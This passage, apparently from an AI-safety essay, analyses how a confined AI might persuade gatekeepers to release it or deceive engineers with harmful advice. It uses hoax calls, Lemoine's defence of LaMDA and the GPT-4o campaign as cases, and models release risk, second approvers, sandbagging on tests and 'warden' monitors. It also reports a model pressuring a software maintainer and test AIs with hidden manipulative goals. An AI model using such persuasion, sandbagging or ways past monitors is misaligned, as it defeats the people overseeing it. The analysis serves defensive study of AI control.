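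In another version of Milgram's experiment, the volunteer only read out the questions while an actor pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum shock. Harmful advice could work similarly, because the engineer hands a recipe to the chemists and somebody else performs the final act. But unlike Milgram's volunteers, who could hear the learner screaming, she might have no sign that anything was wrong.

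Recordings of the experiments show that the experimenter often pressed people much harder than the published script allowed. Many volunteers also seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, which puts them in much the same position as an AI-box gatekeeper who knows there is no AI. Replication attempts have had mixed results. For these reasons, 65% is a poor estimate of how many people would injure a stranger on command. The comparison between versions is more reliable, unless volunteers found some versions more believable than others. Milgram's notes suggest they may have, and the pooled analysis couldn't adjust for it.

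### Hoax calls to restaurants

Between 1994 and 2004, a man pretending to be a police officer phoned fast-food restaurants across the United States and persuaded staff to strip-search employees. He succeeded more than 30 times at McDonald's restaurants alone, according to the Kentucky Court of Appeals in *McDonald's Corporation vs. Ogborn* (2009).

The court describes a call in April 2004 in which the caller told an assistant manager in Mount Washington, Kentucky, that one of her employees had stolen a purse. He offered a choice between a search in the office and one at the police station after an arrest. Staff held an 18-year-old woman in the office for more than three hours and took away her clothes, although she kept objecting and asking to leave. The assistant manager's fiancé came in at the caller's request and followed his instructions to sexually assault her.

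The caller needed little information to begin. He described a suspect, and the manager decided for herself that the description fitted someone on her staff. A few weeks earlier, a Taco Bell manager in Arizona had picked out a 17-year-old customer in much the same way. The caller then asked for a little more at each step.

Some people did refuse. A cook in Mount Washington spoke to the caller for several minutes, told the manager in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work. The caller still had the manager on the line, so he asked whether she was married and had her send for her fiancé instead. Much later a maintenance worker took the telephone, and he and several other employees recognised the call as a fraud. Like the cook, he hadn't been led through the earlier steps, but this time the doubts spread and the call ended. A laboratory could similarly have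 someone who hasn't followed the conversation read the AI's latest request, as long as that person's objection can block the request.

Nobody knows how many calls the man made. According to CBS News' *Strip-Search Hoaxer*, a former FBI agent working for a restaurant chain had documented about 70 by April 2004 and expected to find more. The Louisville television station WHAS11 reports that detectives put the number of strip searches at 70 or more, in as many as 30 states.

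The failures are even harder to count. Overlawyered's *Strip search hoax*, a post on a law blog, says the caller rang dozens of restaurants until someone believed him. But it gives no figures, and it treats a Florida man as the culprit even though a jury had acquitted him. A manager who hung up after ten seconds had little reason to report the call. Seventy successes might therefore have come from 100 calls or from 10,000, and the average restaurant manager would be far easier to persuade in the first case.

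The people who complied don't seem to have been unusually gullible. An editor at a restaurant trade paper described such managers as normally the most "cautious and street-wise" people in the business. The court found evidence that McDonald's had trained its staff to cooperate with the police, knew about the hoaxes and deliberately kept the information from restaurants that the caller hadn't yet reached. It also accepted that proper training or warnings would have prevented further hoaxes from succeeding. In ABC News' *McDonald's Response*, however, the company says it had warned managers several times before the Mount Washington call. Under its manual, managers must never carry out such a search, and must take the caller's details and ring the local police.

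Ringing the police is a good defence because nothing outside the phone call supported the caller's claim to authority. Similarly, if the model writes that the director has approved a network connection, the gatekeeper can ask the director.

A boxed AI would find it much harder to pose as a police officer, because the engineer knows what she is talking to. The managers also believed they were doing their duty, while someone who releases an AI knows she is giving it access it was denied. The hoax calls are therefore better evidence for the advice claim than for the gatekeeper claim. A man with no special knowledge of his listeners used only his voice to get some of them to do serious harm while they thought they were helping. To do the same, an AI would need listeners who trusted it about as much as the managers trusted the police.

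### Trying again with someone else

Milgram's results suggest that a narrower channel makes the average person less likely to comply. But 9 of his 40 volunteers still gave the maximum shock when the experimenter was out of the room. A caller who can keep dialling will usually find someone like them, even if each call has only a small chance of success.

How much this helps a boxed AI depends on how many people it can try and what happens if it fails. The hoax caller could hang up and ring another restaurant, where the manager knew nothing about the last attempt. A prisoner has to approach the same few staff for years, and any of them may report him. An AI with one gatekeeper is more like the prisoner. Rotating the gatekeepers to keep any of them from trusting the AI too much would also give it more people to try.

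Rotation is much safer if the gatekeepers tell each other about the requests they get. The restaurant caller kept going for about ten years partly because his victims didn't share what had happened to them. The incidents varied, embarrassed companies were often reluctant to publicise them, and according to CBS News, police forces noticed the connection only in the last year or so of the calls. If a gatekeeper turns down a strange request and tells nobody, the AI can try it again on the next shift.

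## People who took a chatbot's side

The prison employee who supplied hacksaw blades at Clinton had grown fond of two inmates she saw every working day. More recently, people have become devoted to AI systems they know only through conversation, and some have acted on an AI's behalf. In 2022, a Google engineer sought legal help for a language model. In 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT users campaigned to stop OpenAI from withdrawing their favorite model.

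### The engineer who found LaMDA a lawyer

LaMDA was a language model Google built for conversation. Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer in the company's Responsible AI organisation, started talking to it in autumn 2021 to test it for hate speech, according to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022). He became concerned when it began producing replies about its rights and personhood. He later said that if he hadn't known what it was, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics.

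Lemoine could type questions to LaMDA and read its answers, but he had never seen its code, according to Sightbox's blog post *Silence of the LaMDA*. In an internal document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, he and a colleague wrote up an interview with LaMDA and said that nobody could answer the question definitively yet, but that it deserved to be taken seriously.

Lemoine's next step was less cautious. According to Lemoine in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), LaMDA asked for a lawyer, and he invited one to his home to talk with it. He insisted that he had only made the introduction and that LaMDA had hired the lawyer itself. The lawyer later backed off, and Google denied sending a cease-and-desist letter.

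In early June 2022, Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaching its confidentiality policy (Bloomberg, 2022). He then took his claims to the press and published the interview. Google replied that it had investigated his claims and found them baseless (Kahn, 2022). The company had fired him by the end of July, by which time Fortune (2022) was calling him a former employee. He still believed LaMDA was sentient when Futurism interviewed him in 2023.

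There is no report that Lemoine copied the model, tampered with it or connected it to anything. In the terms used for the locked room, he never released it. But he brought in a second person to listen to it, and then shared its words with a worldwide audience. A gatekeeper can do both without touching the network cable. If LaMDA had been able to write something dangerous to its readers, a rule about who could see its output would have mattered more than a rule about the cable.

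LaMDA probably wasn't trying to persuade Lemoine of anything. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* explains that it drafted several replies and gave the one with the highest rating. This method favours replies that suit the conversation so far. Lemoine (2022) explained that he and his colleague had also joined several sessions to make the published interview, and had edited some of their own questions but never LaMDA's answers. In its first line, LaMDA introduces itself as an "automatic language model for dialog applications". It claims to be a person only later, in reply to a question that assumes it is sentient.

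When somebody else asked whether it thought of itself as a person, LaMDA answered that it was "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said this was because the questioner had never treated it like a person, so it assumed they wanted a robot. Sightbox points out that, by the same reasoning, LaMDA could have picked up that Lemoine wanted a person. A system with a consistent aim of being recognized as a person would probably have given both people the same answer. So LaMDA seems to have strongly influenced Lemoine by following his lead, and a more capable AI that did have such an aim could do the same deliberately.

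Lemoine was an unusual engineer. According to Bloomberg, he said he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist. YES! Magazine's *How Do We Meet the AI Moment?* (2023) recounts that years earlier he had gone to a military prison because he would no longer support American operations in Iraq. Kahn found that nearly all AI researchers thought Lemoine was wrong, and no other LaMDA tester is known to have sought a lawyer for it.

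A laboratory might not have screened Lemoine out, though. Google had employed him to look for faults in the model, which ought to make a person more sceptical than most. Someone with a record of following their conscience, even when they suffered greatly for it, could also look like an ideal gatekeeper, because they would presumably refuse improper orders from a hurried manager. Lemoine had that sort of firmness, but he used it on LaMDA's behalf.

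Google kept control of LaMDA throughout. One convinced employee couldn't change what the company did with it, but Google failed to keep the transcript private.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and stayed the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many people liked its warm, informal way of writing, but OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering.

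On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within three days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back, and paying users could soon choose it again.

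OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second and final time on 13 February 2026, after announcing the retirement on 29 January (OpenAI, 2026). The company explained that it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to change how they worked and preferred its style. It had since made newer models warmer and more adjustable, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

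Supporters kept protesting anyway. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a vigil on 28 February at which some thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. By 11 October, a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, but the campaigners were asking for less. At first they wanted GPT-4o back, then they asked OpenAI to publish it, and in July a coalition of supporters said that a promise not to delete it would at least be a start. OpenAI had not replied. Its rival Anthropic had made such a promise about all its public models in November 2025.

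OpenAI gave in to the campaign within days in August 2025, and GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about six more months. Paying customers were angry, and the company had been selling them GPT-4o the week before, so restoring it cost little and carried no risk that OpenAI hadn't already accepted. Its staff could have made that decision without feeling anything for the model. When the company decided the following January to stop offering GPT-4o, protests didn't change its mind.

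The users who campaigned lost the model they were attached to, but OpenAI says their feedback "directly shaped" the personality of two successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

### How many people were attached?

Nobody has a good count of these people. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the programmer Willison. If OpenAI's 0.1% was a share of a total of that size, about 700,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o each day shortly before it was withdrawn. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI didn't say what total it had used. Campaigners also objected that the 0.1% was artificially low. According to 量子位, they said ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all.

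People can choose a model without being attached to it, and studies of the campaign found mixed motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, examined 1,482 English posts on X from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something like one, and 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief or anger for a public audience.

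Wu collected a larger set of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, running to the end of March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship, while 29% appealed to users' rights. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts, and has so far only partly checked its labels against human judgement. Both studies describe the people who protested, who were presumably among the most attached, and neither can show what share of all users they made up.

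Lai found that posts about having the choice taken away were a central part of the first protest. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before the second removal, but Wu's count of daily posts still peaked around the retirement in February. That removal was permanent, which may be why the notice didn't help.

### Was GPT-4o trying to save itself?

Shortly after GPT-4o's first removal, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" described receiving private messages from people asking for its return. Roon wrote that many were "clearly written by 4o" and found this hair-raising (post preserved in Kellogg, 2025). People who use a chatbot to write their emails will probably use it to write their complaints too. The messages show that GPT-4o was helping its defenders write, but not whether it gave any of them the idea of asking.

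Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, argues that some chatbot personas did give people the idea. In the cases Lopez collected, a persona emerged over many conversations and convinced the user to promote certain interests, including creating more such personas. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* adds that these users often become advocates for AI rights, especially a right to memory and continuity. *Let Emergent AI Lives Continue*, posted on OpenAI's forum, is a plea for the company to carry several named personas into future models.

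The same behaviour would make sense if the users sincerely believed a conscious being was in danger and decided for themselves to help it. Since the persona and the user shape each other over hundreds of messages, it may be impossible to tell afterwards which of them started it. Lopez also considers many of the cases fairly harmless.

In at least one case, though, a chatbot encouraged a user to accept its replacement. Sixth Tone describes a woman who held a funeral for GPT-4o, which she regarded as her husband, and who had planned to cancel her subscription once it was gone. GPT-4o asked her to think of the new model as their child, and she reluctantly subscribed to it. An AI fighting for its own survival would probably not have said this, although the reply did keep her as an OpenAI customer.

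These anecdotes don't amount to evidence that GPT-4o had a plan. Users could come to defend it without one, because a company that adjusts a model towards what users enjoy will tend to produce a model that some users can't bear to lose, and those users will then defend it. Other systems have gone further. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model under test had put pressure on the maintainer of a real software project. The maintainer refused to give way, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

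### Emotional reliance and the choice of gatekeepers

Strong attachments are rare, but milder reliance is fairly common. In a survey of 750 people in Britain, published by Cambridge's Bennett School (2025), nearly 1 in 20 said they relied on a chatbot for emotional support. About 1 in 5 had at least once followed its relationship advice over a therapist's or trusted friend's, and 1 in 50 had chosen to spend time with an AI companion instead of a real person. Even if everybody answered honestly and the sample was representative, sampling error means the true figure for emotional support could be from about 3% to 7%.

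If a laboratory picked 20 gatekeepers at random from a population in which 5% rely on chatbots in this way, the chance that at least one of them did would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A laboratory wouldn't pick at random, and could ask candidates how they use chatbots, but a gatekeeper might start relying on one after taking the job. Kuzminykh, Chevalier and Nobre (2026) studied people who had found companions in general-purpose chatbots, which companies don't sell for that purpose, so a model that somebody consults about chemistry could presumably become a companion too.

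The survey helps show how many people might be open to this kind of influence, but not how far any of them would go, because being willing to break a rule for a chatbot is a much bigger step than relying on it for comfort.

An output cap may not prevent attachment either. Lemoine had been talking to LaMDA for about eight months when he went on leave. At 500 words a day, the engineer's model could send her about 120,000 words in that time, the length of a long novel. A person can grow fond of someone who writes them a page a day, even though a cap would make each exchange less absorbing.

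### Defending an AI and releasing it

Most of these people wanted the AI to go on existing, or wanted others to treat it well. Attachment therefore threatens efforts to switch an AI off more directly than efforts to keep it confined. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that attachment is itself a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. A laboratory that relies on switching an AI off at the first sign of trouble should expect that some of its own staff may argue for waiting. GPT-4o gained roughly six months, which could be a long delay if the trouble were real.

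In the GPT-4o campaign, the demand closest to release was for OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run a copy, and OpenAI could never withdraw it. Fewer people asked for this. A petition for it had 472 signatures in October 2026, about a fiftieth as many as the main petition, though the main one had started ten months earlier. In Wu's data, only 3.5% of the posts that made a demand asked for long-term preservation or independent use, and some of those just wanted OpenAI to keep old versions. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users built their own versions of the model as its retirement approached. But OpenAI was still selling developers access to GPT-4o at the time, so these users didn't need to break into anything.

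None of these people faced the gatekeeper's decision. Lemoine apparently had no authority to release LaMDA, and GPT-4o's users could only ask OpenAI to keep it. The people with authority over GPT-4o were OpenAI's managers and staff, who were not the ones grieving. In November 2025, roon, an OpenAI employee, publicly expressed hope that the model would die soon. GPT-4o's most devoted users also came from an enormous user base, which a boxed AI would not have.

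They also had little reason to think they were defending something dangerous. The coalition that wanted the weights published argued that OpenAI itself had assessed GPT-4o as low risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomous behaviour. Someone who campaigns for a model on those grounds might well refuse to free one they believed could kill people. So the campaign is very little evidence about whether people would deliberately release an AI despite a clear warning, which is what the gatekeeper claim requires.

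Lemoine's case is somewhat more worrying because his view of the model changed while he was testing it. He began by checking LaMDA for hate speech and ended up comparing it to a child. A gatekeeper whose view of a boxed AI shifted in the same way would still remember the warning she had been given, but she might no longer think it applied to the AI she knew.

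## Setting limits when nobody knows how persuadable people are

Google did not know that one of its testers would take LaMDA's side until he did. Similarly, a laboratory with a confined AI has to decide how much the AI may say, and who may act on what it says, before it knows how persuadable each gatekeeper is.

Let p be the chance that one conversation ends in release, B the benefit of the conversation, and L the loss if the AI gets out. Talking to the AI is worth the risk only if B is greater than p × L, so p must be below B/L. If the laboratory would give up the benefits of 100,000 conversations to prevent one release, p must be below one in 100,000.

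The laboratory may have a rough idea of B and L, but it has hardly any idea of p. The AI got out in about half of the recorded AI-box games, while American federal prisons have gone years without an escape. We can't infer much from either figure about a trained gatekeeper facing a superhuman AI. In that case, p could be 10%, or it could be less than one in a billion.

The argument for caution is that a release may be impossible to undo, whereas a laboratory that starts with strict rules can relax them later. Precautions that add little burden are therefore worth taking even if p is probably tiny, but more burdensome ones need a better argument.

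### How small chances add up

If each conversation independently has probability p of ending in a release, the chance of no release in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one release is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 conversations at p = 1%.

| Chance per conversation (p) | 100 conversations | 1,000 conversations | 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
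| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

An engineer who consults the AI every working day has about 1,000 conversations with it in four years. Even if each conversation had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading her to release it, the AI would probably get out during that time.

The formula can give the wrong answer when the conversations aren't independent. Suppose 1% of gatekeepers always give way and the other 99% never do. A laboratory that picks one person for all 100 conversations then has a 1% chance of a release. Rotating gatekeepers, with a different person for each conversation, raises that chance to 63%.

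The risk of a release can be substantial even when a director is fairly sure that p is tiny. Suppose the director is 90% confident that p is one in a million but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1%. Over 100 conversations, the director should put the chance of a release at about 6% (0.1 × 63%), nearly all of it from the unlikely case where p is 1%.

### What clean tests can show

A laboratory could hire skilled persuaders to try to talk its gatekeepers into releasing a confined AI. Suppose they make 300 attempts and all of them fail. If the chance of success on each attempt, p, were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The tests therefore rule out values of p above about 1% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out 0.5%. In general, if n attempts all fail, the upper limit on p at that confidence is about 3/n. To show that p is below one in 100,000,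 the laboratory would need about 300,000 attempts, all of them failures.

An upper limit of 1% doesn't mean that p is likely to be 1%. If the laboratory initially treated every value of p from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its best estimate after 300 clean tests would be 1/302, or about 0.3%. It would then put the chance of at least one release in the next 100 conversations at about 25% (100/401). That initial assumption is pessimistic, and a more optimistic one would give a lower figure. But much of the reassurance would then come from the assumption, because 300 tests aren't enough to distinguish a p of one in 10,000 from one in a billion.

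The tests also measure p only for the persuaders who took part. If persuasion followed the chess rating formula, every 400-point advantage would multiply the odds of success by ten, so a 1% chance would become about 9% with a 400-point advantage and about 50% with an 800-point advantage. Nobody knows how many points separate the best human persuaders from a superhuman AI, so failures by humans can't put a useful limit on what the AI would achieve.

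Testing with the boxed AI itself avoids this problem but creates another, because an AI that recognised the test might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The gatekeepers also have to believe that the danger is real, unlike the players in the AI-box games. A laboratory could give them a release button that secretly switches the AI off. But the laboratory would have to deceive its own staff, and the trick would stop working once they found out. Someone who had pressed the button might also still want to help the AI.

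### Adding a second gatekeeper

Suppose release requires two people to agree, and the AI could persuade each of them in 1% of conversations. If their failures are independent, both give way in only 0.01% of conversations (0.01 × 0.01). The chance of a release over 100 conversations falls from 63% with one gatekeeper to 1% with two. If either person could release the AI without the other, adding the second gatekeeper would instead nearly double the risk in each conversation.

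Two people who work in the same laboratory are unlikely to fail independently. If the AI has nothing effective to say in nine conversations out of ten, but in the tenth finds a message that works on 10% of people, such as a convincing warning of an epidemic, each gatekeeper still gives way in 1% of all conversations. But both give way in 0.1% of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), ten times as often as if they failed independently, and the chance of a release over 100 conversations is nearly 10%. If the second gatekeeper mostly trusts the first, and agrees half the time when the first wants to release the AI, that chance rises to 39%.

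A laboratory can reduce this overlap by choosing a second approver who has a different job, doesn't need the treatment to succeed, and decides before hearing what the first one thinks. Ideally, the second approver also doesn't read the AI's own words. Even so, a gatekeeper persuaded by the AI can argue its case with advantages the AI lacks, such as a long friendship with the second approver.

Extra approvers give much less protection against bad advice. If two engineers can't tell whether a recipe is poisonous, asking a third with the same weakness won't help, so the laboratory needs someone who can test it.

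### Why feeling sure is weak evidence

Asking candidates whether they could resist the AI is easy, but their answers are nearly useless unless susceptible people answer differently from resistant ones. Datawitch, for example, was certain of winning the AI-box game and lost.

Suppose 10% of candidates are susceptible, and 90% of the resistant candidates and 80% of the susceptible ones feel sure they would hold out. Out of 1,000 candidates, 810 resistant people and 80 susceptible ones would be confident. Hiring only confident people would barely reduce the risk, because 80 of those 890, or 9%, would still be susceptible. The percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever both groups feel about equally sure.

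They probably do, because both groups can judge only by the messages they can imagine, and neither has encountered a superhuman persuader. Someone who has resisted human persuaders has some evidence about how they would respond to other humans, but little about how they would respond to a superhuman AI.

Confidence can even make things worse, because people who believe nothing could persuade them have little reason to accept a second approver or a delay.

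### What each protection costs

Every protection makes the AI less useful or slows the laboratory down, and each depends on an assumption that could be false.

| Protection | Main cost | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter outputs | Less detailed answers | Persuasion takes more words than useful advice |
| No private sessions | Staff time for observers | Observers notice what the reader misses |
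| Delay before acting | Slower work, especially in emergencies | The urge to comply fades, and the AI can't renew it |
| Several approvers | Staff time and occasional deadlock | The approvers don't share a weakness |
| No release power for the reader | Slower changes to the AI's access | The reader can't win over whoever has that power |
| An AI adviser that warns the reader | Some good advice goes to waste | The boxed AI can't fool or recruit the adviser |

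Taking away the reader's power to release the AI seems to be the best trade-off. The engineer needs chemistry from the model every day but should almost never need to plug in the cable, so giving that decision to people who never talk to the model barely disrupts the work. Requiring several approvers also adds little work, since they have to meet only when somebody proposes a release. Shorter outputs, by contrast, make every answer less useful.

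Some evidence supports requiring a delay. Most of the opinion change in persuasion experiments had faded within months, and humans playing chess against Leela did better in slow games. But a delay gives the AI a reason to claim that there is no time to wait. A sensible rule would be that only people with independent evidence of an emergency can shorten the delay, whatever the AI says.

Waiting protects against harmful advice only if somebody uses the time to check it. A poisonous compound is just as poisonous after a month, but chemists could spend that month testing it on cells and checking it against a second source that has had no contact with the model.

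Observers could sit with the gatekeeper or read the log afterwards, which is quicker but may be too late. Either way, a gatekeeper who has started to sympathise with the AI can't easily hide it for months. The supervisors at Clinton prison had suspicions about Joyce Mitchell but left her where she was, so a laboratory also has to decide in advance what it will do when an observer is worried. Temporarily moving the gatekeeper to other work, without blame, is probably better than waiting for proof.

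Some broader remedies don't suit a boxed AI. *Artificial Influence* (2023) considers four responses to persuasive AI in society: banning it, requiring AI systems to identify themselves, building truthful AI, and legal remedies. It concludes that none would be airtight. Identification wouldn't help the engineer, who already knows she is talking to an AI, and the threat of a lawsuit won't deter the model. Truthfulness would help her a great deal, but a laboratory that could be sure its model was truthful would have much less need to confine it.

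### An AI that warns the reader

Researchers have tested only the last protection in the table in something like a gatekeeper's situation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make four decisions while chatting with an AI: choosing between job candidates, picking a business strategy to present to a board, investing in a fund, and deciding which files a coding assistant could open. The AI gave honest help in two of the four conversations. In the other two it had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or gaining access to the user's entire home folder.

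Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them a private warning after each of the first AI's messages. It couldn't block or change anything. The researchers deliberately used a weaker model for the warden (Gemini 2.5 Flash) than for the first AI (Gemini 3 Flash).

People's decisions matched the manipulative AI's goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. These figures include some decisions that people might have made anyway. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board pitch. It fell by only 19 points for hiring, a difference that could be due to chance.

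The warden also made people more suspicious of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the decision the AI was meant to help them reach. In the hiring conversations, the warden too often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths for an attempt to steer the user. The harm was milder in the file conversations, where people who became wary of granting access usually offered to upload particular files or paste in the relevant text. Similarly, instead of granting the model a network connection to read a paper, the engineer could print the paper and type in the parts it needs.

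The researchers also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which language models played the users. The manipulative AI succeeded in 34.7% of them without a warden and 12.3% with one. Wardens no more capable than the simulated user still reduced its success to 13.5%, while wardens as capable as the manipulator reduced it to 10.8%. This is encouraging for laboratories without a trusted model as capable as the confined one. But the weak wardens were ordinary commercial models not far behind the manipulator in capability, and a superhuman AI might be much further ahead. The simulated users were also poor stand-ins for people, and the warden reduced the success of honest help more in the simulations, by 14.8 points.

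A single warning system doesn't solve the problem of repeated attempts. At a success rate of 30.4%, three independent attempts against people with wardens would have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as one attempt without a warden. If a warden reduced p, a gatekeeper's chance of releasing the AI in one conversation, in the same proportion, from 1% to about 0.46%, the chance of a release over 100 conversations would fall from 63% to 37%. That would be useful, but a truly independent second approver would reduce the chance much more.

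The warden reads everything the boxed AI writes, so the AI could try to manipulate the warden too. The warden may notice flattery or false urgency, but it would struggle to detect a false recipe. Unless it knows the chemistry, it would see no warning signs in a calm, well-written description of the wrong compound.

### Objections to caution

One objection is that this reasoning can justify anything. If L is large enough, p × L exceeds any benefit however small p is, so the laboratory should never switch the AI on. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward that you can't rule out. The boxed AI could use the same trick by claiming there is a tiny chance that billions of lives depend on its release. A gatekeeper who follows a rule of acting on tiny chances of enormous stakes would therefore be easier to persuade.

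The objection is correct about arguments that rest on a one-in-a-trillion chance, but the case for precautions that take little effort doesn't need such small numbers. People have talked gatekeepers into releasing them in games, and a stranger on the telephone has talked restaurant managers into serious crimes, so a 0.1% or 1% chance of an AI persuading a gatekeeper with no protection isn't fanciful. After a laboratory has added separate approvers, a delay and a warden, the remaining risk may well be too small and too uncertain to justify more. It would be a mistake to keep adding restrictions just because nobody can prove that the chance is zero.

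Critics also point out that restrictions make the AI less useful, and this is largely right. If a treatment would save ten lives a day, delaying it by a month means about 300 more deaths. Inconvenient rules also tend to lapse, as the night counts at Clinton did. A laboratory should therefore put its strictest rules on requests for access, where a refusal does little harm, and let chemistry answers be as long as the chemists can check. But longer answers leave more room for harmful advice, and no arrangement avoids this trade-off completely.

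Effort spent guarding against persuasion may also leave less for likelier dangers. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance per year of escaping through a software flaw and a 0.1% chance of talking its way out. Eliminating the second risk would lower the total by about 0.1 percentage points, while halving the first would lower it by about 2.5. Developers have good reason to worry about technical routes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began the rewrite after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that its new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

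For most laboratories, this is a good reason not to make persuasion the first priority, but a weaker reason to skip the cheapest protections, which also reduce other dangers. Requiring at least two people to connect the cable, for example, also makes the laboratory safer from a bribed employee, an honest mistake or a stolen password.

The last objection, that gatekeepers are already irrelevant because most leading AI systems are connected to the internet, does not apply to every model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes containing models in sandboxes during research, and somebody decides when each one moves on to wider use inside and outside the company.

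Connected systems have also created many minor gatekeepers, such as users who can refuse when a coding assistant asks to open a folder or run a command. Each decision matters far less than releasing a superhuman AI, but there are so many that even a one-in-a-million failure rate would give a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million requests. For these decisions, it makes more sense to limit the damage one wrong approval can do than to train every user to resist persuasion.

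### How companies and the EU treat manipulation

OpenAI used to count persuasion among the dangers it tracked most closely. In April 2025 it published a new version of its rules for severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Persuasion was not among the three tracked categories or the new research categories, which did include sandbagging. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to Fortune (2025), some experts praised the clearer risk categories, while some critics objected to the removal of persuasion.

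Those measures make sense for a chatbot that could influence voters, but a ban on political campaigning does not address a model that tries to persuade one of OpenAI's own engineers. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still listed the tracked categories as biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

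Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1 of its rules, published on 17 April 2026. That was still the newest version in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and warns that it may change substantially.

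If a model reaches the threshold, Google recommends stronger protection against theft of its weights, including measures against insiders. It doesn't recommend the strictest level, because it expects manipulation to do harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself. Before releasing such a model publicly, the company must also judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

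A gatekeeper falls largely outside these rules. Google DeepMind treats manipulation as misuse, people using a model to harm others, and requires the safeguards only when it offers the model outside the company. A separate threshold covers models that are aware enough of their situation, and stealthy enough, to undermine human control. It also applies to risky uses inside Google and is closer to the danger from a boxed AI. But Google defines stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight, and doesn't mention persuading the people doing the overseeing.

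Google also considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now against employees who might misuse these capabilities. A background check may catch someone who arrives with bad intentions, but it would probably pass an honest engineer whom the model later persuades.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute, welcomes the tighter security but criticises Google for explaining too little about who makes decisions. Google doesn't specify who can block a model's release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Those details determine whether a second approver adds protection.

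Other developers assess manipulation too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on it, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of serious risk.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable AI models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based on the code's safety and security chapter. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four main kinds of risk to assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the GovAI review, OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents to meet their European and Californian obligations. So although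 OpenAI's main framework leaves out persuasion, the company can't necessarily ignore it in Europe.
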